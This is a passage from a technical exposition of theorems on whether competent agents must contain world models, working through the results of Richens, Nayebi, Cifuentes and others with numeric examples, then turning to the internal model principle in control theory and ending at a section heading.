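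We could also ask about every way of dividing the 20 cups into two groups. There are 524,287 of these, and an agent that meets the theorem's assumption is competent at bets on all of them. At a depth of 224 and $\delta = 0.1$, its choices reveal the probability of every group to within 0.05. Any distribution that agrees with all of these estimates to within 0.05 is at most 0.1 from the true one in total variation. The required depth is about a fifth of the 1,057 in the table and would be the same for 1,000 cups, but the number of questions doubles with each additional cup.

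With only a few broad groups, we can't chain predictions correctly unless all the states in a group respond in the same way to whatever the agent does next. For example, knowing that the ball is probably in the left half of the tray doesn't tell us whether reaching into cup 7 will retrieve it.

Starting states are harder to group together than outcomes. If a goal let the agent try the action from any state in a group, the agent could choose the state with the best odds for its bet. The successes would then have no single fixed probability for the switch point to reveal. So even a model with only two outcomes per action needs a separate set of questions for each combination of state and action.

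## Average failure rates, random choices and hidden states

The bounds discussed so far apply to an agent that never acts at random, sees the whole state of its environment, and keeps its failure rate below the same $\delta$ on every goal. Few trained systems meet all of these conditions. Newer theorems relax these conditions but guarantee less, and some assume competence at goals that nobody would normally set.

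### Why one failure rate for every goal is too much to ask

An agent's single worst goal determines its worst-case failure rate, and small weaknesses compound over many sub-goals. The earlier agent, which completes each sub-goal with probability 0.99, has a failure rate of about 0.4 over fifty sub-goals and 0.95 over 300. Lu and colleagues show that the worst-case rate of an imperfect agent tends to 1, which is the limiting case of this kind of problem.

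Their remedy is to certify one transition at a time. The procedure checks whether the agent's bets about that transition are consistent with a failure rate of at most $\delta$, and ignores its failures elsewhere. In a maze with 625 cells, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when the objects it needed were at uncertified ones.

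The check requires the true probability of the transition, or a good estimate of it. The procedure can therefore confirm that an agent understands a part of the environment only if we already understand that part ourselves.

### Agents that choose at random

A randomised agent bets on each side with some probability, so it fails less often than a deterministic agent that bets on the wrong side every time. For the sticky door, which opens on 30 per cent of pushes, a wrong bet at $r = 2$ gives a failure rate of 0.38, and tossing a coin halves this to 0.19. An allowed failure rate of 0.2 therefore forces a deterministic robot to switch at exactly 3, but a randomised robot may already toss a coin at 2.

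*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, by Santiago Cifuentes, handles this by looking at which bet the agent makes more often. Let $F$ be the chance that the likelier side comes true, and let $q$ be the probability that the agent bets on it. The agent succeeds with probability at most $qF + (1-q)(1-F)$, and a failure rate of at most $\delta$ requires this to be at least $(1-\delta)F$. Solving for $q$ gives

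$$q \ge \frac{(2-\delta)F - 1}{2F - 1},$$

which is above one half whenever $F$ exceeds $1/(2(1-\delta))$. At $\delta = 0.1$, the agent must favour the likelier side once its chance is above 0.556. For a deterministic agent the corresponding figure is 0.526, so randomising widens the range in which the agent's preference tells us nothing.

The estimate is the highest $r$ at which the agent still favours "more than $r$", or is evenly split, divided by the number of tries $n$. With goals of depth $2n+1$, Cifuentes proves that

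$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{n}} + \frac{2L}{3n} + \frac{1}{n}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

For 50 tries (a depth of 101), with $\delta = 0.1$ and $P = 0.5$, the bound is about 0.12, compared with 0.075 for a deterministic agent at the same depth. Both formulas are loose. A direct calculation from the binomial distribution shows that the randomised agent's preference must still switch at exactly 25 in this case, as a perfect agent's would, though the margin is narrow.

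The theorem holds only for failure rates below one half. An agent that tosses a coin for its opening bet, and then does everything else perfectly, succeeds half the time on each of these goals. Since no agent can succeed more than 100% of the time, this agent's failure rate is never above one half, yet its bets contain no information about the environment. The bound weakens as $\delta$ approaches one half, reaching about 0.27 at $\delta = 0.49$ for the same 50 tries.

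Reading the preference also takes more work. Anyone with access to the agent's action probabilities can look them up, but an outside observer has to repeat each question. If the agent bets one way 55 per cent of the time, the observer needs about 270 repetitions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing that bet in the majority.

### Averaging over the bets

Nayebi also allows random choices and replaces the worst-case failure rate with an average. The agent may fail completely at some goals if it does well enough at the others.

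The proof starts with a single choice between two options, whose chances of success are $u_L$ and $u_R$. If the agent picks the worse option with probability $w$, its chance of success falls short of the best by $w|u_L - u_R|$. Its failure rate is therefore

$$\delta = w\,\frac{|u_L - u_R|}{\max(u_L, u_R)}.$$

In a bet on whether something will happen, the two chances add up to 1. We can write them as $\tfrac12 + m$ and $\tfrac12 - m$, where $m$ is the *margin*, and the formula becomes

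$$\delta = w\,\frac{2m}{\tfrac12 + m} = w\,\frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

The fraction increases with $m$, so wrong bets are more expensive when the margin is large. For every bet with a margin of at least $\gamma$,

$$w \le \frac{\delta}{c(\gamma)}, \qquad c(\gamma) = \frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}.$$

This is Nayebi's Lemma 1. An agent that also makes mistakes after the bet has a higher failure rate for the same $w$, so the inequality still holds. At $\gamma = 0.25$, where the better side has at least a 75 per cent chance, $c$ is two thirds. An agent with a failure rate of 0.04 then bets wrongly at most 6 per cent of the time. At $\gamma = 0.01$ the same failure rate gives a limit above 100 per cent, which rules out nothing, because choosing the worse side barely raises the failure rate when the two sides are nearly equal.

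To estimate a transition probability, Nayebi adds up the agent's probabilities of betting on "more than $r$" over every $r$ from 0 to $n$, subtracts one half, and divides by $n$. For an optimal agent the sum is just the switch point. The proof makes the pessimistic assumption that the agent gets every close bet wrong, and applies the lemma to the rest. If $\bar\delta$ is the failure rate averaged over all combinations of state, action, next state and $r$, then the average error satisfies

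$$\mathbb{E}|\hat{P} - P| \le 2\sqrt{\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}}\;\mathbb{E}\sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{n}} + \frac{\bar\delta}{c(\gamma)} + O\!\left(\frac1n\right).$$

We can choose $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.25$, 50 tries, an average failure rate of 0.04 and transitions that happen half the time, the close bets contribute 0.245 and the failure term 0.06, or about 0.31 in total. The remaining terms shrink in proportion to $1/n$ and, if we use their sizes from the proof, raise the total to about 0.38.

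More tries reduce everything except the failure term, and this is a real effect rather than slack in the proof. Suppose a door never opens, but on 4 per cent of occasions the robot bets that it will open more than $r$ times, whatever $r$ is. Its failure rate is then 0.04 on every bet, and the estimate approaches 0.04 instead of zero as the number of pushes grows.

Cifuentes's method would correctly give an estimate of zero here, because the robot usually bets the right way. But that method depends on the highest $r$ at which the agent favours "more than $r$", so one mistake at $r = 90$ out of 100 would raise the estimate to 0.9. In Nayebi's sum, a single wrong bet can change the estimate by only 0.01. An average failure rate permits such isolated mistakes, so the estimate has to tolerate them.

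This fixed term is why Nayebi's bound can beat the zero prediction only when the average failure rate is below $1/|S|$.

An agent can nearly reach this level without learning anything about what its actions do. In a deterministic environment with 1,000 states, one next state is certain after any action and the other 999 are impossible. An agent that always bets on "at most $r$" is right about all the impossible transitions and wrong about nearly every bet on the certain ones, so its average failure rate is just under 0.001.

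Even for an agent below the threshold, the bound may become useful only when goals are very long. Suppose there are 20 states and each action has five equally likely outcomes. Predicting a probability of zero for every transition gives an average error of 0.05. For an agent with an average failure rate of 0.04, Nayebi's bound falls below 0.05 only after more than 11,000 tries, even with the best choice of $\gamma$.

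Nayebi also points out a limit that applies to perfect agents. Transition probabilities describe how likely each outcome is after each action, but they don't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. For example, a lamp might light half the time, whichever of two buttons we press. Either of two hidden mechanisms could produce those probabilities. In the first, a coin toss decides whether the lamp lights, and the buttons make no difference. In the second, the coin toss decides which button works. If we press the left button and the lamp lights, the right button would also have worked under the first mechanism but not under the second.

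### Betting on observations

When an agent can't see the whole state, it may not know whether it is at the sticky door or at another that looks identical. Its chance of winning a bet is then an average over all the states it could be in, and the same bets can be best in environments whose hidden workings differ.

Nayebi therefore considers predictions of future observations instead of hidden transition probabilities. A *test* consists of a sequence of actions and a set of observations that count as success, such as "go forward twice and see a red light". The probability of success, $p_T(h)$, depends on the *history* $h$, which is everything the agent has observed and done so far. The agent bets on whether the test will succeed, and the test's actions then take place whatever it bet.

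Nayebi's Theorem 2 follows directly from Lemma 1. For example, if the average failure rate is 0.02 and half of the tests have a margin of at least 0.25, the agent bets wrongly on those clear tests at most 6 per cent of the time. This is less surprising than the equivalent result for navigation goals, because the agent's only task is to make a prediction. Nayebi argues that the betting format loses no generality, since any agent could privately commit to one of two plans before acting. But the theorem still assumes that the agent does well at these bets, and success at ordinary tasks doesn't guarantee that.

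Good bets also don't reveal the probabilities behind them. Suppose a machine has a hidden switch. After one step its lamp turns green or red and stays that way for ever, whatever anyone does. The chance of green might be 60 per cent or 90 per cent. Any test of this machine comes down to whether staying green counts as success, and whether staying red does. With either chance, the best bet is that the test will succeed if green counts and fail if it doesn't. So we can't work out which chance is right, even from the best bets on every possible test. Nayebi proves this as Proposition 1, using an environment with four hidden states.

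With the sticky door we could get around this by asking about ten pushes, because each push was a fresh trial, but the lamp gives us only one trial per history. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav assume that the environment can be reset, so that the same history can recur. They show that an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a predictive model of its observations. Resets that only approximately reproduce the agent's earlier situation add a small, bounded error. But the result assumes an optimal agent, and many real situations don't allow resets.

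Nayebi's alternative is to change the bet. The agent chooses between the test and a lottery with a known chance of winning, $\lambda$. An agent that knows the lamp has a 60 per cent chance of turning green prefers the lamp to a lottery at 55 per cent and prefers a lottery at 65 per cent to the lamp. With $K$ evenly spaced lotteries, the estimate $\hat p$ is the agent's probability of choosing the test, averaged over the lotteries. Nayebi's Theorem 3 bounds its mean squared error:

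$$\mathbb{E}\,(\hat{p} - p)^2 \le 2\bar\delta + \frac{1}{4K^2}.$$

The table gives the square root of this bound for ten lotteries. For comparison, if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, always guessing one half gives a root-mean-square error of 0.29.

| Average failure rate | Bound on root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.005 | 0.11 |
| 0.02 | 0.21 |
| 0.04 | 0.29 |
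| 0.10 | 0.45 |

An agent can have an average failure rate of 0.02 and still be wrong about a probability by almost as much as the bound allows. Suppose the lamp is certain to turn green, but the agent behaves as if the chance were 80 per cent. It wrongly prefers the lotteries at 85 and 95 per cent and chooses correctly in the other eight cases. The two mistakes reduce its chance of winning by 0.15 and 0.05, so its failure rate averaged over the ten bets is 0.02, although its probability for green is off by 0.2. Most wrong choices between similar odds reduce the chance of winning only slightly, so a low average failure rate is weak evidence that the agent's probabilities are accurate.

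Threshold bets work for any history and any test, without assumptions about how the environment evolves, so Nayebi suggests they might apply to frontier agents in open-ended settings. But each set of bets yields only one prediction. To get a compact model that can make predictions of any length, Nayebi's Theorem 4 assumes a small set of core tests whose probabilities determine the probabilities of all other tests through fixed linear rules.

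Recovering those rules requires much better performance. Suppose there are five core tests, five actions and ten possible observations, and we can find five histories that each make one core test certain and the others impossible. The theorem's error guarantee then applies only if the average failure rate is below about 0.0001, no matter how many lotteries we use.

### Goals that refer to what the agent can't see

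Cifuentes recovers the hidden transition probabilities. The bound for randomised agents applies unchanged, even in an environment where every state looks the same to the agent.

This is possible because the goals still refer to the true states. For example, a blindfolded robot's goal might be for the sticky door to open at most three times in its next ten pushes. If the robot moves about and tries actions at random, with no deadline, it will eventually push the door ten times, and each push will open the door with the usual probability. Random movement gives the robot the best achievable chance of success once it has placed its opening bet, so only the bet requires knowledge. The robot may achieve its goal without ever finding out that it has.

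A competent agent of this kind must know the probabilities of events it can't observe. Someone who can see the true state would have to judge whether the agent had succeeded, and the agent would need some source of information about the hidden events, such as that person's feedback during training.

The proof also depends on the agent not being penalized for slowness. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if time mattered, because wandering at random would no longer be the best plan. If the goals referred only to observations, an agent in an environment where every state looked the same could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. The paper leaves open which transitions can be recovered from goals about observations in less extreme cases.

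### What the agent has to remember

Hidden states also create a need for memory. Nayebi's Theorem 5 concerns two histories that end with the same observation but require opposite bets. Suppose a test has at least a 75 per cent chance of success after the first history and at most a 25 per cent chance after the second. If the agent's memory is the same after both, it must bet on success with the same probability $q$ each time. It is then wrong with probability $1-q$ after the first history and $q$ after the second, an average of one half. By Lemma 1, its average failure rate on that test is at least one third.

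If an agent confused such histories in one in ten of an evaluation's comparisons, its average failure rate would be at least 0.033. Conversely, an agent with an average failure rate of 0.02 can confuse them in at most 6 per cent of comparisons. Nayebi extends the argument to changing mixtures of tasks, where memory must track the current mixture, and likens the variables that track it to emotions.

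An agent can have a low average failure rate and still do badly on rare tasks. If only 1 per cent of tests depend on whether a warning light came on earlier, the agent can forget the light completely and add less than 0.01 to the average.

Yamin and colleagues measure competence by expected score, and require the agent to do well in every environment. In the earlier example of two buildings with identical corridors, let $\rho$ be the minimum probability of reaching the end of the corridor, $\gamma$ the discount per step (no longer a margin), and $T$ the latest step at which the agent gets there. Let $\Delta$ be the action gap, which is how much better the right action is than any unsuitable one. An agent that turns the wrong way with probability $w$ could gain at least $\rho\gamma^T\Delta w$ by correcting itself. If its shortfall is below

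$$\tfrac12\,\rho\,\gamma^T\Delta,$$

it must therefore turn the right way more than half the time in both buildings. Identical memories would produce identical choices, so the agent's memory must differ between the buildings.

With the one-point loss and 1 per cent discount from the earlier example, an agent that reaches the end of the corridor by step 20 with probability 0.9 has a generous limit of 0.37 points. But the gap $\Delta$ assumes perfect play after the action, so a mistake that the agent can quickly undo has a small gap and therefore a lower limit.

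The paper's own experiment is an example of this. Yamin and colleagues built a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork with an upper and a lower arm. The agent is told which end to reach, but a hidden setting determines whether the "up" and "down" actions work normally or are swapped. Success earns one point, each step subtracts 0.01, and the discount is again 1 per cent.

They trained several kinds of network on this task, with eight runs of each. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the hidden setting from the network's internal activity at the fork. They also trained a decoder to predict the next position from that activity and the chosen action. The baseline in the table always predicts the most common next position.

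| Network | Success rate | Probe accuracy on later visits | Decoder error | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Sees its last three observations and the actions between them | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent, sees observations | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent, also sees its last action | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| No memory, told the setting | 1.00 | not reported | 0.00 | 0.50 |
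| Recurrent, told the setting | 0.78 | not reported | 0.00 | 0.52 |

On the first visit to the fork, the probe did no better than chance for any of the four networks that had to infer the setting, because nothing in the corridor indicates it. After a network with memory had tried an arm and come back, the probe could almost always identify the setting from the network's activity.

These results fit the idea behind the theorem, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them. An agent that wastes one step at the fork loses only about 0.02 points, so the theorem applies only to agents with a shortfall below about 0.0095. An agent that doesn't know the setting has to guess, and undoing a wrong guess takes two extra steps. However it guesses, its expected shortfall is at least about 0.019 in one of the two settings, so no agent can meet the theorem's condition here unless someone tells it the setting.

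The difficulty arises because the theorem measures shortfall against the best policy for each environment separately, and such a policy never has to find out which environment it is in. Any effort the agent spends on finding out therefore adds to its shortfall. The theorem is most useful when the agent can get this evidence early and with little effort, for example from a sign at the entrance to each building.

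The success rates also measure the value of memory imperfectly. The recurrent network with access to the setting succeeded only 78 per cent of the time, no more often than the best one without access, so a lack of information can't explain all the failures.

The decoder tests another of the paper's theorems. If an agent's memory is enough to predict the value of every action for a set of simple one-step goals, the theorem shows that a decoder can recover the local transition probabilities from that memory, as far as those goals can distinguish them. Good performance alone doesn't establish that the memory meets this condition. Among the networks that had to discover the setting, the one with the highest success rate, 0.88, also had the highest decoder error, 0.33.

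## Which tasks an agent must be good at

An agent's choices can reveal a probability only if a different probability would have called for different choices. A set of tasks is therefore "broad enough" to determine a probability to within some margin if no single policy could do well on every task in two environments where that probability differs by more than the margin.

An agent can be good at long and varied tasks without having learned the probabilities that govern its environment. Suppose every goal we give a robot has the form "eventually reach this room, then eventually that one", and so on. In a finite environment where every state is reachable from every other, a robot that moves at random gets everywhere sooner or later. It is therefore optimal at every such goal, however many rooms the goal lists, whether a sticky door opens on 30 per cent of pushes or on 3 per cent. The diagnostic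 goals in Richens and colleagues' proof instead require the robot to commit itself before the first push, and it can't undo the outcome of any push.

### Counting the goals

Theorem 1 as stated covers every goal up to some depth. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 100 state-action pairs. A simple goal combines any set of these pairs with one of three timings, so there are about $4 \times 10^{30}$ of them. Each extra sub-goal multiplies the number of possible sequences by that figure. An either-or goal can offer any selection of those sequences, so the number of either-or goals is 2 raised to the number of sequences. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* points out that this growth is doubly exponential.

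The proof only requires the agent to be good at the diagnostic goals, which are the counting bets. Nayebi counts $n|A||S|^2$ of these goals, where $n$ is the number of tries, $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S|$ is the number of states. With 50 tries (a depth of 101), 5 actions and 20 states, there are $50 \times 5 \times 20^2 = 100{,}000$ goals.

| Goals in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions | Approximate number |
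|---|---|
| All goals of depth 101 | $2^{10^{3089}}$ |
| Goals of depth 101 that offer only two sequences | $10^{6177}$ |
| Counting bets in the proof | 100,000 |
| Bets we must offer if we find each switch point by halving | 12,000 |

The number of counting bets is manageable here, but it grows with the square of the number of states. A building with 20 lamps, each on or off, has about a million states. If the agent has one switch per lamp, there are about $10^{15}$ counting bets, and offering them all at a thousand per second would take about 35,000 years. Each additional lamp more than quadruples the number of bets.

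If we knew in advance that each switch worked only its own lamp, we could treat the building as 20 separate systems with two states each, and 4,000 bets would be enough, but the theorem doesn't assume this structure. It requires only that the agent would do well at all the bets if offered them. Nobody has to offer them all, but we need some reason to believe that the agent would do well.

### Goals with only two options

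The formal version of a counting bet with 50 tries offers about $10^{15}$ sequences, while Cifuentes's simpler goals offer only two, $r$ successes in a row or $n$ failures in a row.

If a success has probability $p$, the best achievable chances are $p^r$ and $(1-p)^n$. An optimal agent goes for the successes as long as

$$\frac{r}{n} \le \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln p}.$$

The right-hand side rises from 0 to 1 as $p$ rises from 0 to one half. If we increase $r$ one step at a time, the value at which the agent switches to failures gives this ratio to within $1/n$. Solving for $p$ magnifies the error by a factor that grows with $\ln n$, so the error in $p$ is at most $2\ln(n+1)/n$. For probabilities above one half, successes and failures swap roles.

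With the sticky door and $n = 100$, an optimal robot prefers 29 openings to 100 failures but prefers 100 failures to 30 openings, so the probability must lie between 0.297 and 0.302. The general bound of 0.092 is much looser.

The error shrinks faster than in Theorem 1 because neighbouring options never become nearly equal. Each extra opening divides the run's probability by about 3.3, however long the run already is, so a failure rate of 0.1 hardly moves the switch point. For imperfect agents, the proof requires goals about three times as deep and a failure rate below one half, but the error still shrinks like $(\log n)/n$.

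Cifuentes describes this as a result about less general agents. The goals are simpler to state, but a small error in the agent's estimate can produce a high failure rate, as with the run-based goals in the 20-state experiment. If a robot estimates 0.31 instead of 0.3 for the sticky door, its worst failure rate with 100 tries is 0.18 on the counting bets and 0.81 on the two-option goals.

### Does ordinary competence carry over?

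The theorem would be most useful if we could infer from an agent's success at ordinary tasks that it would also do well at these bets. If we have to test the agent on the bets themselves, we are in effect asking it for the probabilities, and the theorem mainly adds the arithmetic for turning the agent's answers into numbers.

There is a reasonable case that competence carries over to counting bets. A counting bet is physically easy, since the robot only has to flash a light or sound a horn and then push a door repeatedly. An agent that can follow any clear instruction should be able to follow this one. Richens and colleagues also argue that training on many tasks pushes an agent towards learning a model that it could then use for tasks it never met in training. This may well be true, but using it to support the theorem's assumption would be circular, because it presupposes that ordinary training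 produces a model, which is what the theorem was meant to show.

Some ordinary choices work like the bets. Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel through the sticky door, with time for only one push, or by another route that works 60 per cent of the time. Its choice shows whether it treats the door as more or less than 60 per cent likely to open. Enough such choices, with different known odds for the other route, would narrow down the probability. But if the robot has time to keep pushing, it can deliver every parcel without knowing how often the door opens. Richens and colleagues make a similar point about evolution, suggesting that animals may have needed world models because they got no second attempt in dangerous situations.

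The case against is that developers have little reason to train or test agents on goals like these. Skill at a task also often comes without the ability to answer questions about it, as with Gigerenzer's outfielders. And an agent might fail the bets for reasons unrelated to its knowledge of the door, such as treating the choice between light and horn as a formality.

The 20-state experiment can't settle this, because its agents were model-based. A better test would train agents only on ordinary tasks and then offer them the bets. Richens and colleagues suggest applying their algorithm to existing agents that follow instructions written in temporal logic, which would be closer to such a test.

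Such a test could use a random sample of bets if we only want the average failure rate that Nayebi's theorem requires. A thousand bets would give the average to within about 0.03, provided that we know the true odds. This is accurate enough to detect an agent that bets blindly, but not for the building with 20 lamps, where Nayebi's bound can beat the zero prediction only if the average failure rate is below one in a million. We would need millions of bets to establish that.

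### Changing the environment instead of the goal

Other tasks require other kinds of knowledge. Nayebi shows that tests divided into separate blocks favour agents that keep the information for each block separate. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) keep the agent's goal fixed and change the environment. They prove that an agent that performs well across enough changes must have learned an approximate causal model.

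A causal model here is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent makes one decision and receives a score, or *utility*, that depends on the decision and on some of the variables. Regret is the absolute amount by which the agent's expected utility falls short of the best possible, whereas the failure rate is a relative measure.

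The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The agent copes with every *local intervention*, a change that sets a variable to a fixed value or transforms it by a fixed rule, and with every random mixture of such changes. It knows which change has occurred.
- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment, so no single policy is best everywhere.
- The decision doesn't affect any of the variables that determine the utility. This fits classification and prediction, but not most control tasks.
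- We know the utility function and which variables exist.

The conclusion holds for almost all environments. Exceptions require an exact coincidence, such as a variable that changes the spread of the utility but never its average.

One of the paper's examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had some treatment. Suppose a painkiller is worth 0.6 to a patient with inflammation and $-0.4$ to one without, and the doctor can't see who has inflammation. We want to know whether a certain infection causes the inflammation. Suppose a drug has cleared the infection from everyone on the ward, and let $y$ be the proportion of patients who still have inflammation. The painkiller is then worth $y - 0.4$ per patient on average.

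To find $y$, we mix two wards. A patient comes from the cleared ward with probability $q$, and otherwise from a ward where everyone has inflammation. The doctor knows $q$ but not where the patient came from. The average value of the painkiller is

$$q(y - 0.4) + (1-q)\,0.6,$$

which is zero at $q = 0.6/(1-y)$. If an optimal doctor stops giving the painkiller when $q$ passes 0.75, then $y$ must be 0.2. We can do the same for a ward where everyone has the infection. If the answer there is 0.5, the infection causes inflammation, directly or through something else. Richens and Everitt's proof repeats this step, working backwards from the variables that affect the utility to their causes.

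A doctor with a regret of up to 0.05 could switch anywhere between about 0.69 and 0.81, so our estimate of $y$ could be anything from 0.13 to 0.26. In general, the error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. This error can hide weak causes. If the two proportions were 0.20 and 0.25 instead of 0.2 and 0.5, we might not be able to tell that they differed, and we would leave the arrow out, although every arrow the procedure includes is real.

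Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables and an arrow between them in a random direction. They simulated an agent that chose the better decision unless the worse one was within the allowed regret, in which case it chose at random. Even when the allowed regret was 30 per cent of the original difference in value between the two decisions, the method found the right direction in about 90 per cent of environments, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Because the simulation computed the agent's decisions from the true environment, the experiment tested the recovery method and not whether training produces causal knowledge.

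An agent can succeed at many goals in one unchanging environment without knowing what causes what. Suppose a lamp and a buzzer always come on together, at random, on half of all time steps. The lamp might trigger the buzzer, or the buzzer might trigger the lamp. The transition function is the same in both cases, and an agent that knows this function can plan perfectly for any goal. But if someone unplugs the lamp, the agent needs to know which one triggers the other to predict whether the buzzer will still sound. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

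The difference disappears if the agent itself can unplug the lamp. Unplugging is then one of its actions, so the transition function includes the result and a diagnostic goal can test it.

Few real agents could meet the requirement to cope with every local intervention. Knowing which change has occurred makes the task easier, but the theorem also covers agents that can cope without being told, since they could cope if told. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes how an agent that already has a causal model could plan without being told, by tracking the probabilities of different changes as well as different states.

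Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to decisions that do affect the environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) address this case, which includes sequential control, in *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*. "Mediation" means the decision affects the utility partly by changing the environment.

### A single reward function

The other extreme is an agent with one fixed objective in one environment. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider such an agent in an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions, where the reward depends only on the state and isn't the same in every state. The agent sees the full state, has no memory and never acts at random. They calculate that if its policy is optimal, learning the policy gives an observer exactly $n \log_2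 m$ bits of information about the environment.

The observer initially treats all possible sets of transition probabilities as equally likely. There are $m^n$ possible policies. For any two of them, we can turn an environment where the first is optimal into one where the second is optimal by swapping the effects of the actions on which they differ. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of environments, and ties are so rare that they can be ignored. Learning which policy is optimal narrows the possibilities by a factor of $m^n$, which is $n \log_2 m$ bits of information. This holds whether the agent maximises total reward over a limited time, discounted reward or average reward.

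For 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits. Writing the policy down takes the same number of bits, so the policy carries as much information as it can. But the transition function has 1,900 independent probabilities, so that is only about one fortieth of a bit per probability. The 12,000 yes-or-no answers in the earlier table could carry up to 12,000 bits.

The 46 bits consist of comparisons, for example, that action 2 has better prospects than the others in state 7. They don't determine any individual probability, much as a myopic agent's choices rank its actions without showing how likely each is to work.

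Even a constant policy carries the full 46 bits, because the information in Harwood and colleagues' result is about what the actions do, not about which state the environment is in. Nobody could learn anything about the weather from the earlier example of the heater that always runs, but someone who knew nothing about the heater would learn that running it is the best choice in every kind of weather.

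The figure also depends on what the observer already knows. Harwood and colleagues show that it holds for any starting beliefs that treat the actions alike, but an observer who knew how the heater worked would learn nothing new from the policy.

The result applies only to optimal policies, and the paper leaves nearly optimal ones as an open problem. The same counting argument gives part of the answer if we measure mistakes by the number of states in which the agent picks the wrong action. There are 3,121 policies that differ from a given one in at most two of the 20 states. Someone who knows only that a policy is right in at least 18 states therefore gets roughly 35 bits of information from it instead of 46. A limit on lost reward is harder to translate into bits, because a wrong action in a state that the agent rarely visits may barely reduce the reward.

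## Approximate regulation in control theory

Control theory has a much older theorem that, like Harwood and colleagues' result, covers only the ideal case. The internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976, specifies what a controller must contain to remove an error completely. Engineers have since spent decades building controllers that remove most of the error, so we can see what happens to the theorem's conclusion when a small error remains.

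### The exact principle

The *plant* is the system we want to control. A *disturbance* is an external signal that pushes the plant's output away from its target, and *regulation* means bringing the output back to the target and keeping it there.

Suppose a controller adjusts a lamp to keep a desk at a fixed brightness. On a dull day, daylight alone leaves the desk 100 units short of the target. Each unit of power adds $g$ units of light, so supplying power $u$ leaves an error of $e = 100 - gu$.

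When $g = 1$, a controller that always supplies 100 units of power has no error, but as the lamp ages and $g$ falls to 0.8, the same setting leaves the desk 20 units short. Francis and Wonham therefore require *robust* regulation, which keeps working despite small changes in the plant. Sontag, in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, stresses that these changes apply only to the plant.

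An *integrator* meets this requirement. Its output changes at a rate proportional to the error, $\dot{u} = ke$, so it keeps raising the power while the desk is too dark and stops only when the error is zero. It ends up supplying 100 units to the new lamp and 125 to the old one.

No linear controller without an integrator can do this. When the error is zero, such a controller has zero input, so its only possible steady output is also zero, and the lamp would go out. An integrator holds its last value when its input is zero, so it can produce the constant signal needed to cancel a constant disturbance.

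If the disturbance is periodic, such as a fan's shadow crossing the desk at a steady rhythm, the controller needs an oscillator at the same frequency. Astolfi, Praly and Marconi (2021), in *Nonlinear Robust Periodic Output Regulation of Minimum Phase Systems*, quote Francis and Wonham's general statement that the controller needs "a suitably reduplicated model of the dynamic structure of the exogenous signals". Exogenous signals come from outside the plant and the controller, and they include moving targets as well as disturbances. The proof of necessity in *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) uses only target signals, so the controller needs the model even when nothing disturbs the plant.

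Paunonen and Pohjolainen (2014) prove in *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation* that, for a large class of linear systems, a stabilising controller regulates robustly if and only if it contains a suitable internal model.

The integrator models the disturbance but not the lamp. It works for any positive $g$, so someone who inspected the controller could tell that it cancels constant disturbances, but not how much light a unit of power gives. A world model in Richens and colleagues' sense would have to include how much light a unit of power gives, because it describes the effects of actions.

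### With a small tolerance, high gain is enough

Suppose we accept an error of up to a fraction $\eta$ of the disturbance. A *leaky integrator* gradually loses what it has stored:

$$\dot{u} = -au + ke.$$

It comes to rest when $u = ke/a$. Substituting this into the equation for the error shows that the remaining error is a fraction $a/(a+gk)$ of the disturbance, so we need

$$\frac{a}{a+gk} \le \eta.$$

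For $\eta = 0.01$ and $g = 1$, $k$ must be at least $99a$. The leak rate $a$ can be as high as we like if $k$ is high enough to match, so a controller whose memory decays within a millisecond can do as well as one whose memory takes an hour to decay.

The controller doesn't need a memory at all. With a plain gain, $u = Ke$, the relative error is $1/(1+gK)$, so it is enough that

$$K \ge \frac{1-\eta}{\eta g},$$

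which is 99 in this case. The controller then supplies 99 units of power and leaves the desk one unit short. With the old lamp the desk is 1.25 units short, and raising $K$ to 124 brings the error back below one unit.

For a linear system and a disturbance at frequency $\omega$, the general condition is

$$|1 + L(i\omega)| \ge \frac{1}{\eta}.$$

Here $L(i\omega)$ is the *loop gain*, a complex number that describes how one pass through the controller and the plant changes the size and timing of a signal at frequency $\omega$. For $\eta = 0.01$, the size of $L$ must be at least 99, and 101 is always enough. Zero error would require infinite gain at $\omega$. A linear controller of finite size can have infinite gain at $\omega$ only if part of it oscillates at $\omega$ on its own, and this part is the copy that the exact principle requires.

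For any tolerance above zero, the gain at $\omega$ only has to be large, and a plain gain can meet that requirement by being large at every frequency. Approximate regulation therefore doesn't require even an approximate copy of the signal's dynamics, since a plain gain isn't an approximate integrator in any useful sense.

### When the gain can't be high

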